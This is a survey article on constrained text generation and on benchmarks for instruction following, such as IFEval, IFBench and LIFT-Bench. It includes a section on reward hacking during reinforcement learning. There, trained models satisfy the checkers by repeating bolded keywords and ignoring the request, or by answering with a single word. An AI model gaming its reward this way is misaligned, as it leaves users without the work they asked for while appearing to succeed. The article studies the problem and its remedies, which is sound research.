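"The big brown Glasgow" has the right word in fourth place, so a checker would accept it, but it gets a low weight because the model assigns "Glasgow" a very low probability there. The method detects after three words that a draft has gone wrong, early enough to put the remaining effort into better ones, though strictly speaking it does not look ahead.

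Weights can also correct for masking. If only 1% of the model's probability falls on allowed tokens, Lew and colleagues multiply the draft's weight by 0.01, which penalizes drafts that can continue only with unlikely tokens. In their five-letter test, this method produced a continuation that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

Loula and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on formal tasks, such as writing Python code and database queries. Correcting the weights and redrawing the drafts both improved accuracy. Small models using the full method beat models more than eight times their size. The method also did better than methods that applied the constraints only to finished texts, and it used a fifth to a tenth as many drafts.

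Redrawing can make results worse when the weights are misleading. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes how overconfident scores make a program discard good drafts before their value becomes clear. A slower alternative is to backtrack by deleting recent tokens. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) compares one such method with sequential Monte Carlo. Backtracking time grows at least with the square of the text's length, while sequential Monte Carlo's grows only in proportion to the length if the drafts run in parallel.

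### DisCIPL

Normally a person has to write the search program for each new kind of constraint. In Grand and colleagues' system, DisCIPL, GPT-4o instead reads the request and writes the program, a short Python script that directs Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as it generates the text. GPT-4o's prompt includes programs that the researchers wrote for other types of task, but not for the type under test. If a program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and can try again.

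The researchers used nine of COLLIE's 13 structures, with 32 drafts for each sentence and 8 for each paragraph. They also wrote four puzzles. GPT-4o mini graded the coherence of all answers, including failed ones, from 1 to 10.

| Method | Sentences | Coherence of sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 4% | 9.0 | 60% | 8% |
| Llama with ordinary beam search | 4% | 9.3 | 62% | 3% |
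| DisCIPL, checking finished drafts only | 11% | 8.6 | 79% | 25% |
| DisCIPL, weighting without redrawing | 87% | 5.3 | 80% | 38% |
| DisCIPL, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 5.7 | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.1 | 87% | 25% |
| o1 | 95% | 7.7 | 99% | 82% |

Ordinary beam search did not improve Llama's sentences because it searches for probable text, whether or not that text meets the constraint. Checking finished drafts helped only a little. Results improved much more when the program intervened while Llama was writing.

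The reported averages for sentences appear to give extra weight to the types with the fewest prompts. In a plain average over the four types, Llama scores 7% alone and 76% to 84% with the two best versions of DisCIPL, while GPT-4o scores 32% and o1 scores 96%. The ranking is the same, but the results for individual tasks are more informative than either average.

| Task | Llama alone | With sequential Monte Carlo | GPT-4o | o1 |
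|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with an exact number of characters | 0% | 84% | 7% | 84% |
| Sentence with an exact length and three fixed words | 0% | 81% | 3% | 98% |
| Sentence with short words only | 0% | 86% | 21% | 100% |
| Sentence with three given words anywhere | 27% | 53% | 96% | 100% |
| Paragraph with given last words | 0% | 20% | 51% | 83% |

DisCIPL helped most where a program could count or place words for Llama. It helped much less when a sentence had to end with a given word, because the program can't just insert that word and stop; the sentence has to be able to end there. One program that GPT-4o wrote for this task let Llama keep writing until the required word turned up. Even with the researchers' own program, Llama succeeded only 56% of the time. This was also o1's worst task of the nine.

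Redrawing can do harm, as in the task with three given words, where success fell when the number of drafts rose above eight. The program scored fluency with a general prompt that did not mention the required words, so drafts containing those words received low probabilities and the program tended to drop them.

The high success rate on the Glasgow sentence is weak evidence about planning. The program counts the words and inserts the fixed ones, so a finished draft passes whether or not Llama prepared for them. Any preparation shows up in the coherence score, which was only 4.7 for this type of sentence. o1 scored 6.5 and also met the constraints more often. Redrawing raised Llama's score from 3.5 to 4.7, and coherence rose with the number of drafts across the sentence tasks. The search therefore supplied some lookahead, but not enough to make the sentences read well.

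Constrained sentences from DisCIPL read worse than those from Ctrl-G, at least when each is compared with what its own model wrote unaided. The two studies used different models, tasks and graders, but a difference between the methods could also explain the result. Ctrl-G's helper influences every word leading up to a required phrase, while DisCIPL's weights can only favor the best of the drafts that Llama wrote.

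DisCIPL also depends on GPT-4o turning the request into a correct program. When the request was for a sentence of exactly 102 characters, one program used all 102 and then added punctuation, making the sentence too long. Another converted Llama's words to lower case before comparing them with "Oxford", so it never found a match. COLLIE's requests began as formal expressions, so they should be fairly easy to turn back into code.

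The puzzles were less regular, and the results varied widely. With sequential Monte Carlo, Llama wrote a valid poem of eight lines with eight words each in 70% of runs, compared with 1% for GPT-4o alone. But it scored only 20% on a grant abstract of 75 to 100 words that had to avoid 17 terms, compared with 98% for GPT-4o alone. Replacing the programs that GPT-4o wrote with the researchers' own raised the average over the four puzzles from 42% to 70%, so much of the shortfall came from GPT-4o's programs. Each puzzle had only ten runs per method.

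### Filling positions in any order

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for every blank at once, rather than writing from left to right. It keeps some of these predictions, often the ones with the highest probability, then predicts the rest again given the kept tokens. For COLLIE's beach sentence, a user could put "soft", "beach" and "math" in place first and have the model fill the gaps between them.

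The blanks stand for tokens, which limits an approach that otherwise looks ideal for planning constraints, because a user who wants ten words may not know how many tokens they will take. *Flexible-length Text Infilling for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a way to vary the length, but notes that pretrained diffusion models still lag behind autoregressive ones. In *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025), diffusion models included an average of 3.6 to 3.7 of four required words, or roughly 91%. This is lower than GPT-4's coverage on CommonGen, though the tasks differ.

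The clearest evidence that order matters comes from Sudoku, where the right digit for an early cell can depend on any later cell. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) trained models of equal size from scratch. The autoregressive model solved none of the puzzles, while diffusion models that could see the whole grid solved nearly all. The autoregressive model had to give the digits in a fixed order without working out the solution first, so its failure doesn't show what a reasoning model could do.

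*Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) changed only the order in which a diffusion model filled the cells. The model solved 76.6% of puzzles when the order was based on human solving methods and 91.8% when a second, trained component chose the order.

But freedom to choose the order is not enough. In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the general-purpose diffusion model LLaDA-8B solved at most 28% of Sudoku puzzles before extra training and over 90% after it. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search in Generation Order* (2026) searched over both the order and the tokens with LLaDA, but accuracy on Sudoku stayed low. The model's scores hardly distinguished grids that broke the rules from grids that did not, so the search had little to guide it. Sequential Monte Carlo likewise can't pick out good drafts if its weights don't reflect their quality.

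### Constraints as links between positions

In *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, Su and Zhang (2026) supply the constraints from outside the model. Their method, FactorDLM, represents a constraint as a set of links between positions in the text. In each round, the diffusion model scores the options for every blank, and a program finds the highest-scoring combination that satisfies all the links. The program keeps the entries with the highest model confidence and repeats the process for the remaining blanks.

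For some constraints, FactorDLM's method is far more efficient than checking the text from left to right. Suppose a text has to give ten answers, each A, B, C or D, and then repeat them in the same order. An automaton that reads from left to right needs at least 4¹⁰ states, or about a million, to keep track of all ten answers. FactorDLM needs only ten links, each joining an answer to its copy with a table of 16 combinations. Left-to-right checking is more efficient for a rule about a running total, because a program has to store only the total so far, while a link for the rule would have to join every position at once.

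Su and Zhang tested three diffusion models on nine tasks. With FactorDLM, every output satisfied all the stated constraints, compared with 0% to 79% of outputs without it. The search added 0.4% to 6.9% to the running time, not counting the time spent listing the possible itineraries for one task. Some of LLaDA-8B's answers satisfied the constraints but were still wrong.

| Task | Correct without FactorDLM | Correct with it |
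|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 33.7% | 100% |
| Coloring a graph so that neighbors differ | 0.9% | 100% |
| Trip planning | 0% | 84.7% |
| Writing a requested JSON record with cross-references | 0% | 41.4% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0% | 1.0% |

The perfect Sudoku score is no evidence of the model's ability, because each puzzle has only one solution and the program would find it even if the model's scores were all equal. Su and Zhang found that simple rules could solve three of their five standard benchmarks without a model. In the arithmetic task, the constraints covered the form of the expression but not its value, and LLaDA-8B did no better than chance. Always using the same template would have succeeded 13.2% of the time.

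Some constraints link too many positions at once for FactorDLM to handle. In a task about placing chess queens, it did not attempt 110 of 1,483 boards, because its tables would have needed up to a billion entries.

The order of filling still mattered in a task that combined a JSON record with a short free-text note. The models copied the requested phrase correctly in all 240 records when the program fixed the record's structure before the note, but never when it chose everything in a single pass. Free text could be at most three tokens long, so even the last seven words of the Glasgow sentence would exceed the limit.

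## Training on checkable constraints and whether the skill transfers

A checker can guide a search, grade a finished text, or supply the reward in training. Training changes the model's weights so that the model no longer needs the checker when it writes. It also makes high benchmark scores harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to follow constraints in general, or may have learned only the types of constraint that the benchmark tests.

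### How IFEval builds and scores its prompts

To make each of IFEval's 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues added one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic task. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and then to reword the rest. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. Some of the instructions hardly restrict the answer. In one prompt, the question is who built the first artificial ice rink and the limit is "less than 487 words", but the sample answer is about ten words long.

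IFEval's strict scoring checks each answer as written. Its loose scoring also checks seven edited versions, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. An email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" fails under strict scoring if the model puts the sentence in bold, but passes under loose scoring. The share of prompts for which GPT-4 met every constraint rose from 76.9% under strict scoring to 79.3% under loose scoring. Loose scoring can also wrongly pass an overlong answer, because deleting a line can bring it under the word limit.

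By 2025, GPT-4's score no longer stood out. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. By then, developers had begun generating training data from IFEval's own list of constraint types.

### Turning a checker into a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a prompt several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the better answers more probable. Pyatkin and colleagues use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

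advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to explain tides in at least 50 words and without commas. The model gives four answers, and each answer earns one point for every constraint it meets.

| Answer | At least 50 words | No commas | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 words, no commas | Yes | Yes | 2 | +1.41 |
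| 70 words, three commas | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| 31 words, no commas | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 40 words, two commas | No | No | 0 | −1.41 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the last. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. A model therefore can't learn from a constraint it never meets. Pyatkin and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, which makes at least one success more likely.

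Rewarding a model for meeting constraints could, in principle, teach it to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed with their puzzle that a model can learn to predict the last steps of an answer without learning to choose the first one well. A reward for meeting a constraint depends on the whole text and also applies to its opening words, so training makes openings that tend to lead to the required ending more probable.

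### IFBench and the gap between two scores

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models could follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Each prompt adds one or two constraints to a real, previously unpublished user request, and human annotators checked that the constraints suited the request.

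GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because many of the new constraints are also harder. For example, avoiding commas would probably be easier for a model with no special training on IFEval than writing only in words of prime length, which hardly anyone does.

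Training experiments give a better test of whether the skill transfers. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two models on pairs of good and bad answers built from 433 of IFEval's prompts and variations on them. They tested the models on IFEval's other 108 prompts and on IFBench.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
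|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2% | 90.7% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% | 88.0% | 22.5% | 36.4% |

The Qwen model gained 20 points on familiar types and less than 6 on new ones, which suggests overfitting. But the Llama model gained almost twice as much on new types as on familiar ones, so practice on IFEval's types can carry over, though how much depends on the model. Both models still failed most of IFBench.

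### What helps a model with new types

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. Training on this mixture raised the score of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench.

The researchers then found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on more types of constraints also helped. When the researchers kept all of IFTrain and added IFEval's types a few at a time, IFEval scores rose with each addition, while IFBench scores changed less.

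The range of values used in training also mattered. A model trained on upper limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. So a model can learn a rule partly in terms of the particular numbers it saw in training. Leaving all length or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores noticeably, but leaving out letter case or format constraints hardly changed them.

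The researchers also compared instruction-tuned models with base models, which they prompted to reason before answering.

| Family | Instruction-tuned: IFEval | IFBench | Base, reasoning first: IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92.2% | 44.6% | 88.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.1% | 45.9% | 87.8% | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 74.5% | 44.6% | 70.4% | 46.6% |

In all three families, the models that reasoned before answering scored lower on the familiar constraint types and higher on the new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the higher scores. Their explanation fits the results on COLLIE, but the two groups of models also differ in their earlier training and, apparently, in how many tokens they could use.

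A different result suggests that having a draft can help. In IFBench's second format, the model rewrites a finished answer to meet a constraint. The instruction-tuned Qwen model met 72% of the constraints this way, compared with 46% when it wrote the answer from scratch. The Qwen model that reasoned first did slightly worse when rewriting (50%, compared with 56% from scratch), perhaps because it could already write its own drafts.

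Some of the new constraint types in IFBench overlap with the training types in IFTrain. One type, which requires a given keyword at a given place in a given sentence, is in both. Others are closely related. For example, one IFTrain type requires one keyword to appear once and another twice, while an IFBench type requires four keywords to appear one, two, three and five times.

Both lists include constraints that need planning. IFTrain has a type that fixes the last word of every sentence, and IFBench has one that requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. Tülu 3 improved most on IFBench's group of word constraints, which includes that second type, rising from 7% to 48%. But most of the group requires little planning, and the researchers don't break the score down by type, so the improvement may have come from the other types.

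### Scores in 2026

Laboratories now report IFBench scores for their own and competitors' models. The highest scores appear in Qwen's August 2026 model card and on NVIDIA's page about its Nemotron models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B* reports scores for small models.

| Model | IFBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | Qwen |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 82% | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 79.1% | Qwen |
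| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.5% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.2% | Qwen |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 39.2% | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 25.8% | Liquid AI |

Small models still show the gap of 2025. LFM2.5-VL-3B scores 82.3% on IFEval, and Gemma-4-E4B scores 87.9%.

General ability doesn't explain how the large models rank on IFBench. In Qwen's own table, Claude Fable 5 beats Qwen3.8-Max by 10 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and by 12 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming, but trails it by 19 on IFBench. Training on similar constraints could explain this. IFTrain has been public since 2025, so developers can prepare models for IFBench much as they once did for IFEval.

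### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the request

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It is an obvious risk here because IFEval's and IFBench's checkers test only whether an answer meets the constraints, not whether it does what the user asked.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from one of their trained models. The prompt described a flower shop and asked what price cut would maximize its profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model wrote those five words in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers.

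Constraints can also push a model towards very short answers. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with a reward that depended only on the checkers. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model's complete answer was "China", which earned full marks. The median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of the model's answers were under 30 words long and earned a high reward.

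This casts some doubt on the gains on IFBench, which also counts a one-word answer as a success when the constraint bans repetition. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers against the request with the constraint removed, and it rated the trained model's answers lower than the original model's. Some of the apparent progress on unfamiliar constraints may therefore come from the trained model more often satisfying the constraint at the expense of the request.

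Their remedy adds a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If V is the reward from the checkers, the final reward is

V + 1 if V is above zero and the reward model's score is above 7,

V − 0.5 if V is above zero and the score is 7 or lower,

V if V is zero or lower.

With one constraint, a good answer that meets it scores 2, a bad answer that meets it scores 0.5, and any answer that breaks it scores 0. With several constraints, a good answer that misses one can outscore a bad answer that meets them all. The flower prompt has four constraints. If each is worth one point, the list of bold words would score 3.5 for meeting all four, while a good solution that met the other three but fell a few words short would score 4.

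| Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but most of the improvement on IFBench disappeared. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the drop in scores as slight, which fits the IFEval results better than the IFBench results. The two runs also used different training settings, so the reward model may not be responsible for the whole difference.

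### LIFT-Bench

Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs tried to prevent this by making the request part of the score. In LIFT-Bench, which they released in October 2026, a model has to write a document on a given topic. Most tasks come with an outline, and each constraint applies to a single section. For example, the history section of a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, trace the event's origins and discuss its importance to the sport.

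Checkers handle the language and the keyword, and a judge handles the two requirements on content. For a task with an outline,

score = 0.1 × (share of structure constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints met),

where the structure constraints require the right headings and some prose under each. This is close to a per-constraint rate, so a high score doesn't mean that most documents are free of errors.

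The content requirements reduce the reward for hacking but don't remove it. Goldstein and colleagues write that an answer which meets every formatting constraint but has no meaningful content would score close to zero, though their formula doesn't guarantee this. In the hockey example, a few German words with "tournament" repeated three times would meet two of the section's four constraints and earn half of its credit.

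A program built the tasks from a list of Wikipedia topics. It had a language model write outlines and possible constraints, then drew different numbers of constraints for the same outlines. This produced 784 tasks in ten groups. Eight groups have short or long outlines, with four levels of constraints per section. The other two have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval. The researchers tested 17 models, with eight answers per task.

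| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Strong models handled long lists of constraints well on documents with outlines. GPT-5.5's score on short documents fell only from 0.97 at the lowest density to 0.93 at the highest. Goldstein and colleagues also looked at sections that kept the same number of constraints while other sections gained more. Each step up in density lowered a section's score by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, so constraints elsewhere in the document lowered the weaker model's score more. The decline is much gentler than the one Vasileva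 found, probably because the constraints are easier and only a few apply to any one passage. They also require little planning, because a writer can add a missing keyword or emoji almost anywhere in a section.

### Why whole-document constraints scored so low

No model scored above 0.85 on either group of tasks that lack an outline, although these tasks have far fewer constraints than the tasks with one. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that constraints on a whole document are the hardest kind. They show that the number of constraints can't explain the lower scores, since nearly all the models they compared did worse without an outline even when both kinds of task had ten constraints or fewer.

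Several of their other results suggest that these scores reflect something besides ability. GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5, although it trailed by 37 points on documents with outlines. The two groups allow up to 6 and up to 10 constraints per task, yet GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on one and 0.72 on the other. If the difficulty lay in satisfying several constraints at once, the longer lists should have been harder, as they were in experiments by Vasileva and by Harada and colleagues.

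Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 gives even stronger evidence, because the two share a base model and differ only in their later training. They tied on documents with outlines, but GLM-5.3 scored 18 points lower on documents without outlines. A change in how the model formats or introduces its answers could cause this gap without any loss of skill.

Contradictory constraints may cause some of the drop, because the program that builds the tasks never checks whether a task's constraints conflict. But they can't explain most of it. After training on both kinds of task, Qwen3-32B scored 0.90 on the whole-document tasks, up from 0.60 and higher than any of the 17 models, so most of the constraints must be possible to satisfy.

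A more likely cause is how much text the checkers read. When a constraint applies to a section, a program extracts that section first. Without an outline, the checker gets the entire response, so an English title above a German text, or a friendly opening line before a text in capitals, might count as a failure. The judge is unlikely to have caused the low scores, since it accepted 292 of 305 answers in a separate test where it was given whole documents. If it also accepted nearly everything here, and handled about half of the constraints, then the checkers passed GPT-5.5 on only about 42% of the rest. That is implausibly low for requests to write in German or use a word three times.

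Goldstein and colleagues don't report which constraints failed on these tasks, so this explanation is a guess. Rescoring the answers with IFEval's loose rule would show how much opening and closing lines affect the scores. Until someone does that, the whole-document scores are poor evidence that GPT-5.5 follows instructions no better than GPT-5 nano, or that such constraints are hard in themselves.

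### LIFT-Train and IFTrain compared

LIFT-Train contains 34,258 tasks from the same program and uses LIFT-Bench's score as its reward. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on it for 180 steps and compared the result with their IFTrain run. The comparison includes AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two tests that neither training set is modeled on.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
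|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

LIFT-Train prevented the collapse into short answers. The median length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer under 30 words earned a high reward. The researchers also trained on only the tasks without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, and again saw no collapse. This supports their view that the content requirements prevented the collapse, although the topics and constraint types still differed from IFTrain's. They did not test IFTrain with Pyatkin and colleagues' reward model added, so the comparison doesn't show which remedy works better.

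The evidence that LIFT-Train teaches a more general skill is much weaker. Its gains on AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and IFBench were each less than one point. Even the 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may overstate what the model learned, because the same judge graded the training and test answers, and a model can learn what a particular judge tends to accept.

Transfer was better when the layout of the task changed but the types of constraint stayed the same. Training Qwen3-32B only on tasks with outlines raised its score on tasks without them from 0.60 to 0.81, and training it only on tasks without outlines raised its score on tasks with them from 0.69 to 0.80. Gains were mostly limited to certain types of constraint, as on CTGBench, where training helped far more with local constraints than with global ones.

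## How the tests can mislead and how to design a better one

LIFT-Bench's low scores on whole documents may be caused more by its checkers than by the models. Researchers have documented faults in several other benchmarks, some large enough to change which model scores higher.

### Judges that accept bad answers

MultiChallenge normally uses GPT-4o as its judge. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it found that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores model responses" and switched to o3-mini, which graded much more accurately on the samples OpenAI inspected. OpenAI gives no error rate for either judge. Scores from the two judges aren't comparable, so a new model may seem to beat an old one only because a different judge graded it.

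Goldstein and colleagues measured their judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with human labels for 305 answers to LIFT-Bench's judged constraints.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 221 | 6 |
| People rejected | 45 | 33 |

They summarize the agreement with an F1 score, which for either verdict is

F1 = 2 × agreements / (2 × agreements + disagreements),

where an agreement is a case in which people and the judge both gave that verdict. This comes to 0.90 for accepting and 0.56 for rejecting, with an average of 0.73. The judge hardly ever rejected a good answer, but it accepted 45 of the 78 bad ones. When it received the whole document instead of the relevant passage, it accepted 68 of them.

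Such a lenient judge makes models look more alike. If these error rates held for every model, a model that actually met 80% of the judged constraints would score 89%, and one that met 60% would score 81%, so a 20-point gap would shrink to 8. The true error rates on the benchmark may differ, because the researchers chose the 305 answers partly based on an earlier judge's verdicts.

Training can improve a judge. *AdvancedIF* (2025) presents a benchmark and a judge trained to apply lists of criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.728 for that judge, compared with 0.515 for an untrained one.

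Clearer criteria can also help. For their benchmark, Mehta and colleagues had the writer of each criterion grade a sample answer by hand and check that the judge gave the same verdict. The writer then edited the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

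### Checkers that misread answers

The appendices to Vasileva's paper audit the checkers in detail. In an earlier version of Constraint Saturation Evaluation, with 30 types of constraint, 5,733 of 55,962 recorded failures were wrong or doubtful. Nearly two-thirds of these came from notes that models had added to their answers. For instance, a model might write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note saying it avoided "j", which breaks the rule. Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on banned letters. Some models bolded the first letter of each sentence to mark their acrostic, and the checker treated the asterisks as the first letters.

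Vasileva then asked models to put their final answers between tags and graded only the text inside. Checks on the expanded version found new faults. The program that split text into sentences also split up tables and bullet lists, which caused 33% to 59% of the near misses sampled on sentence order. Another fault affected logic puzzles with answers in JSON. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on them from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed these faults and rescored the answers, but the checker still marks some correct rankings wrong because it can't read their format. These made up about 27% of the sampled failures on a ranking task.

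Reviewing failures doesn't reveal answers that pass when they shouldn't. A separate audit of answers that passed a check for code blocks found that the blocks were empty in 82% of them, and in 100% of those from GPT-5.5. The paper describes this checker as requiring blocks that aren't empty.

Some disagreements are about definitions, such as whether "he's" is one word or, as in COLLIE, three units. Vasileva's prompts avoid this by defining a word as anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" is one word. But they don't define a sentence, and the audit found that the "1." in a numbered list could count as a sentence.

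### Settings and lost answers

Settings can also change rankings. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked second in Constraint Saturation Evaluation because it had a higher token limit than the other models. Vasileva also left out 397 of the model's 4,527 responses because of safety refusals and technical errors. Counting those as failures would lower its all-constraints rate from 49.6% to roughly 45%, which would still place it second.

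You can't always tell from a model's name whether it reasoned. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 with "minimal" reasoning is a different model from the one ChatGPT uses to answer without reasoning, so a score for "GPT-5 without reasoning" could refer to either.

A grading program can also fail to separate a model's answer from the rest of its response. In Constraint Saturation Evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's per-constraint and all-constraints rates are both 22.4%, while Llama 3.1 405B's are 46.4% and 12.4%. DeepSeek's equal rates suggest that each answer met either all of its constraints or none. Vasileva attributes this to missing tags. About 27% of DeepSeek's responses lacked them, so the program graded the whole response, including the reasoning, which tended to fail all the constraints at once.

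The missing tags explain only part of the result. The per-constraint rate counts every constraint equally, so long prompts affect it more, while the all-constraints rate counts every prompt equally. Suppose a model passes a prompt with one constraint and fails all three constraints in another. Its per-constraint rate is 25% and its all-constraints rate is 50%. DeepSeek did far better on short prompts, so if each of its answers had met either all of its constraints or none, its all-constraints rate would have been higher than its per-constraint rate. Both rates were 22.4%, so some answers must have met only some of their constraints, and the match is partly a coincidence.

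Missing tags on 27% of responses also can't explain failures on 78% of prompts. The output limit probably caused more failures, since DeepSeek handled more constraints when it had more tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. It ranks third of 15 models on the all-constraints rate and eleventh on the per-constraint rate.

### Impossible prompts, human scores and artificial requests

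If some prompts have no solution, even a perfect writer can't score 100%. MOSAIC, the benchmark introduced in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, gives each prompt up to 20 constraints from a list of 21. One constraint requires a response in JSON, and another requires a special marker at the beginning. A response that starts with the marker isn't valid JSON, so a response can meet both constraints only if the marker goes inside the JSON text and the checker accepts it there. About 90% of prompts with 20 constraints should contain this pair.

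Benchmark designers guard against impossible prompts in several ways. Weng and colleagues reviewed CTGBench's prompts and removed or revised those that looked impossible, such as a long passage made entirely of five-syllable words. Writers for ComplexBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), were told to make sure that every request had at least one reasonable answer. *ComplexIF* dropped four of IFBench's 58 constraint types because they didn't combine well with open topics or other constraints. A stored solution, like those COLLIE takes from real texts, is stronger evidence that a prompt is possible than a reviewer's opinion, because anyone can run it through the checker.

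A test can also mislead when a puzzle has more than one correct answer but the checker accepts only one. This was true of 106 of the 189 logic puzzles in the earlier version of Constraint Saturation Evaluation.

Few of these benchmarks report how well people do. Vasileva notes that models' limit of five or six constraints is close to estimates of human working memory, such as seven items plus or minus two. But no people took the test. People can reread the instructions and revise a draft, so memory may not be what limits them. They might manage more constraints than GPT-5.5, or they might give up on the exact counts much sooner.

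Many of the tests also use requests that nobody would make at work, such as one for a text whose sentence lengths read the same forwards and backwards. Vasileva calls prompts with twelve constraints a stress test and says that real systems typically combine two to six broad ones. Artificial requests let researchers isolate a skill by changing one thing at a time, but they are poor evidence of how often a model will fail in office work.

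### Tests based on professional work

Three benchmarks try to come closer to real use.

| | AdvancedIF | ComplexConstraints | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,645 | 75 | 4,000 |
| Written by | People | Experts in various fields | A program, from templates |
| Requirements per prompt | 6–10 on average | 10–40 | 1–20 |
| Graded by | Judge | Judge | Checkers and a judge |
| Best models | About 75% | 40.4% | – |

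AdvancedIF includes single requests, conversations, and standing instructions from a developer. In one conversation, a user rules out songs unsuitable for families, and the model has to follow this restriction several turns later when it suggests a karaoke playlist.

ComplexConstraints comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. One of its prompts asks for a weekly staff schedule at an Indian restaurant, with 18 interacting constraints. They cover the languages staff speak, days off, and a dishwasher for every night shift. The benchmark also tests for unstated requirements. For example, some employees have religious restrictions on preparing pork, which a good manager would take into account without being told.

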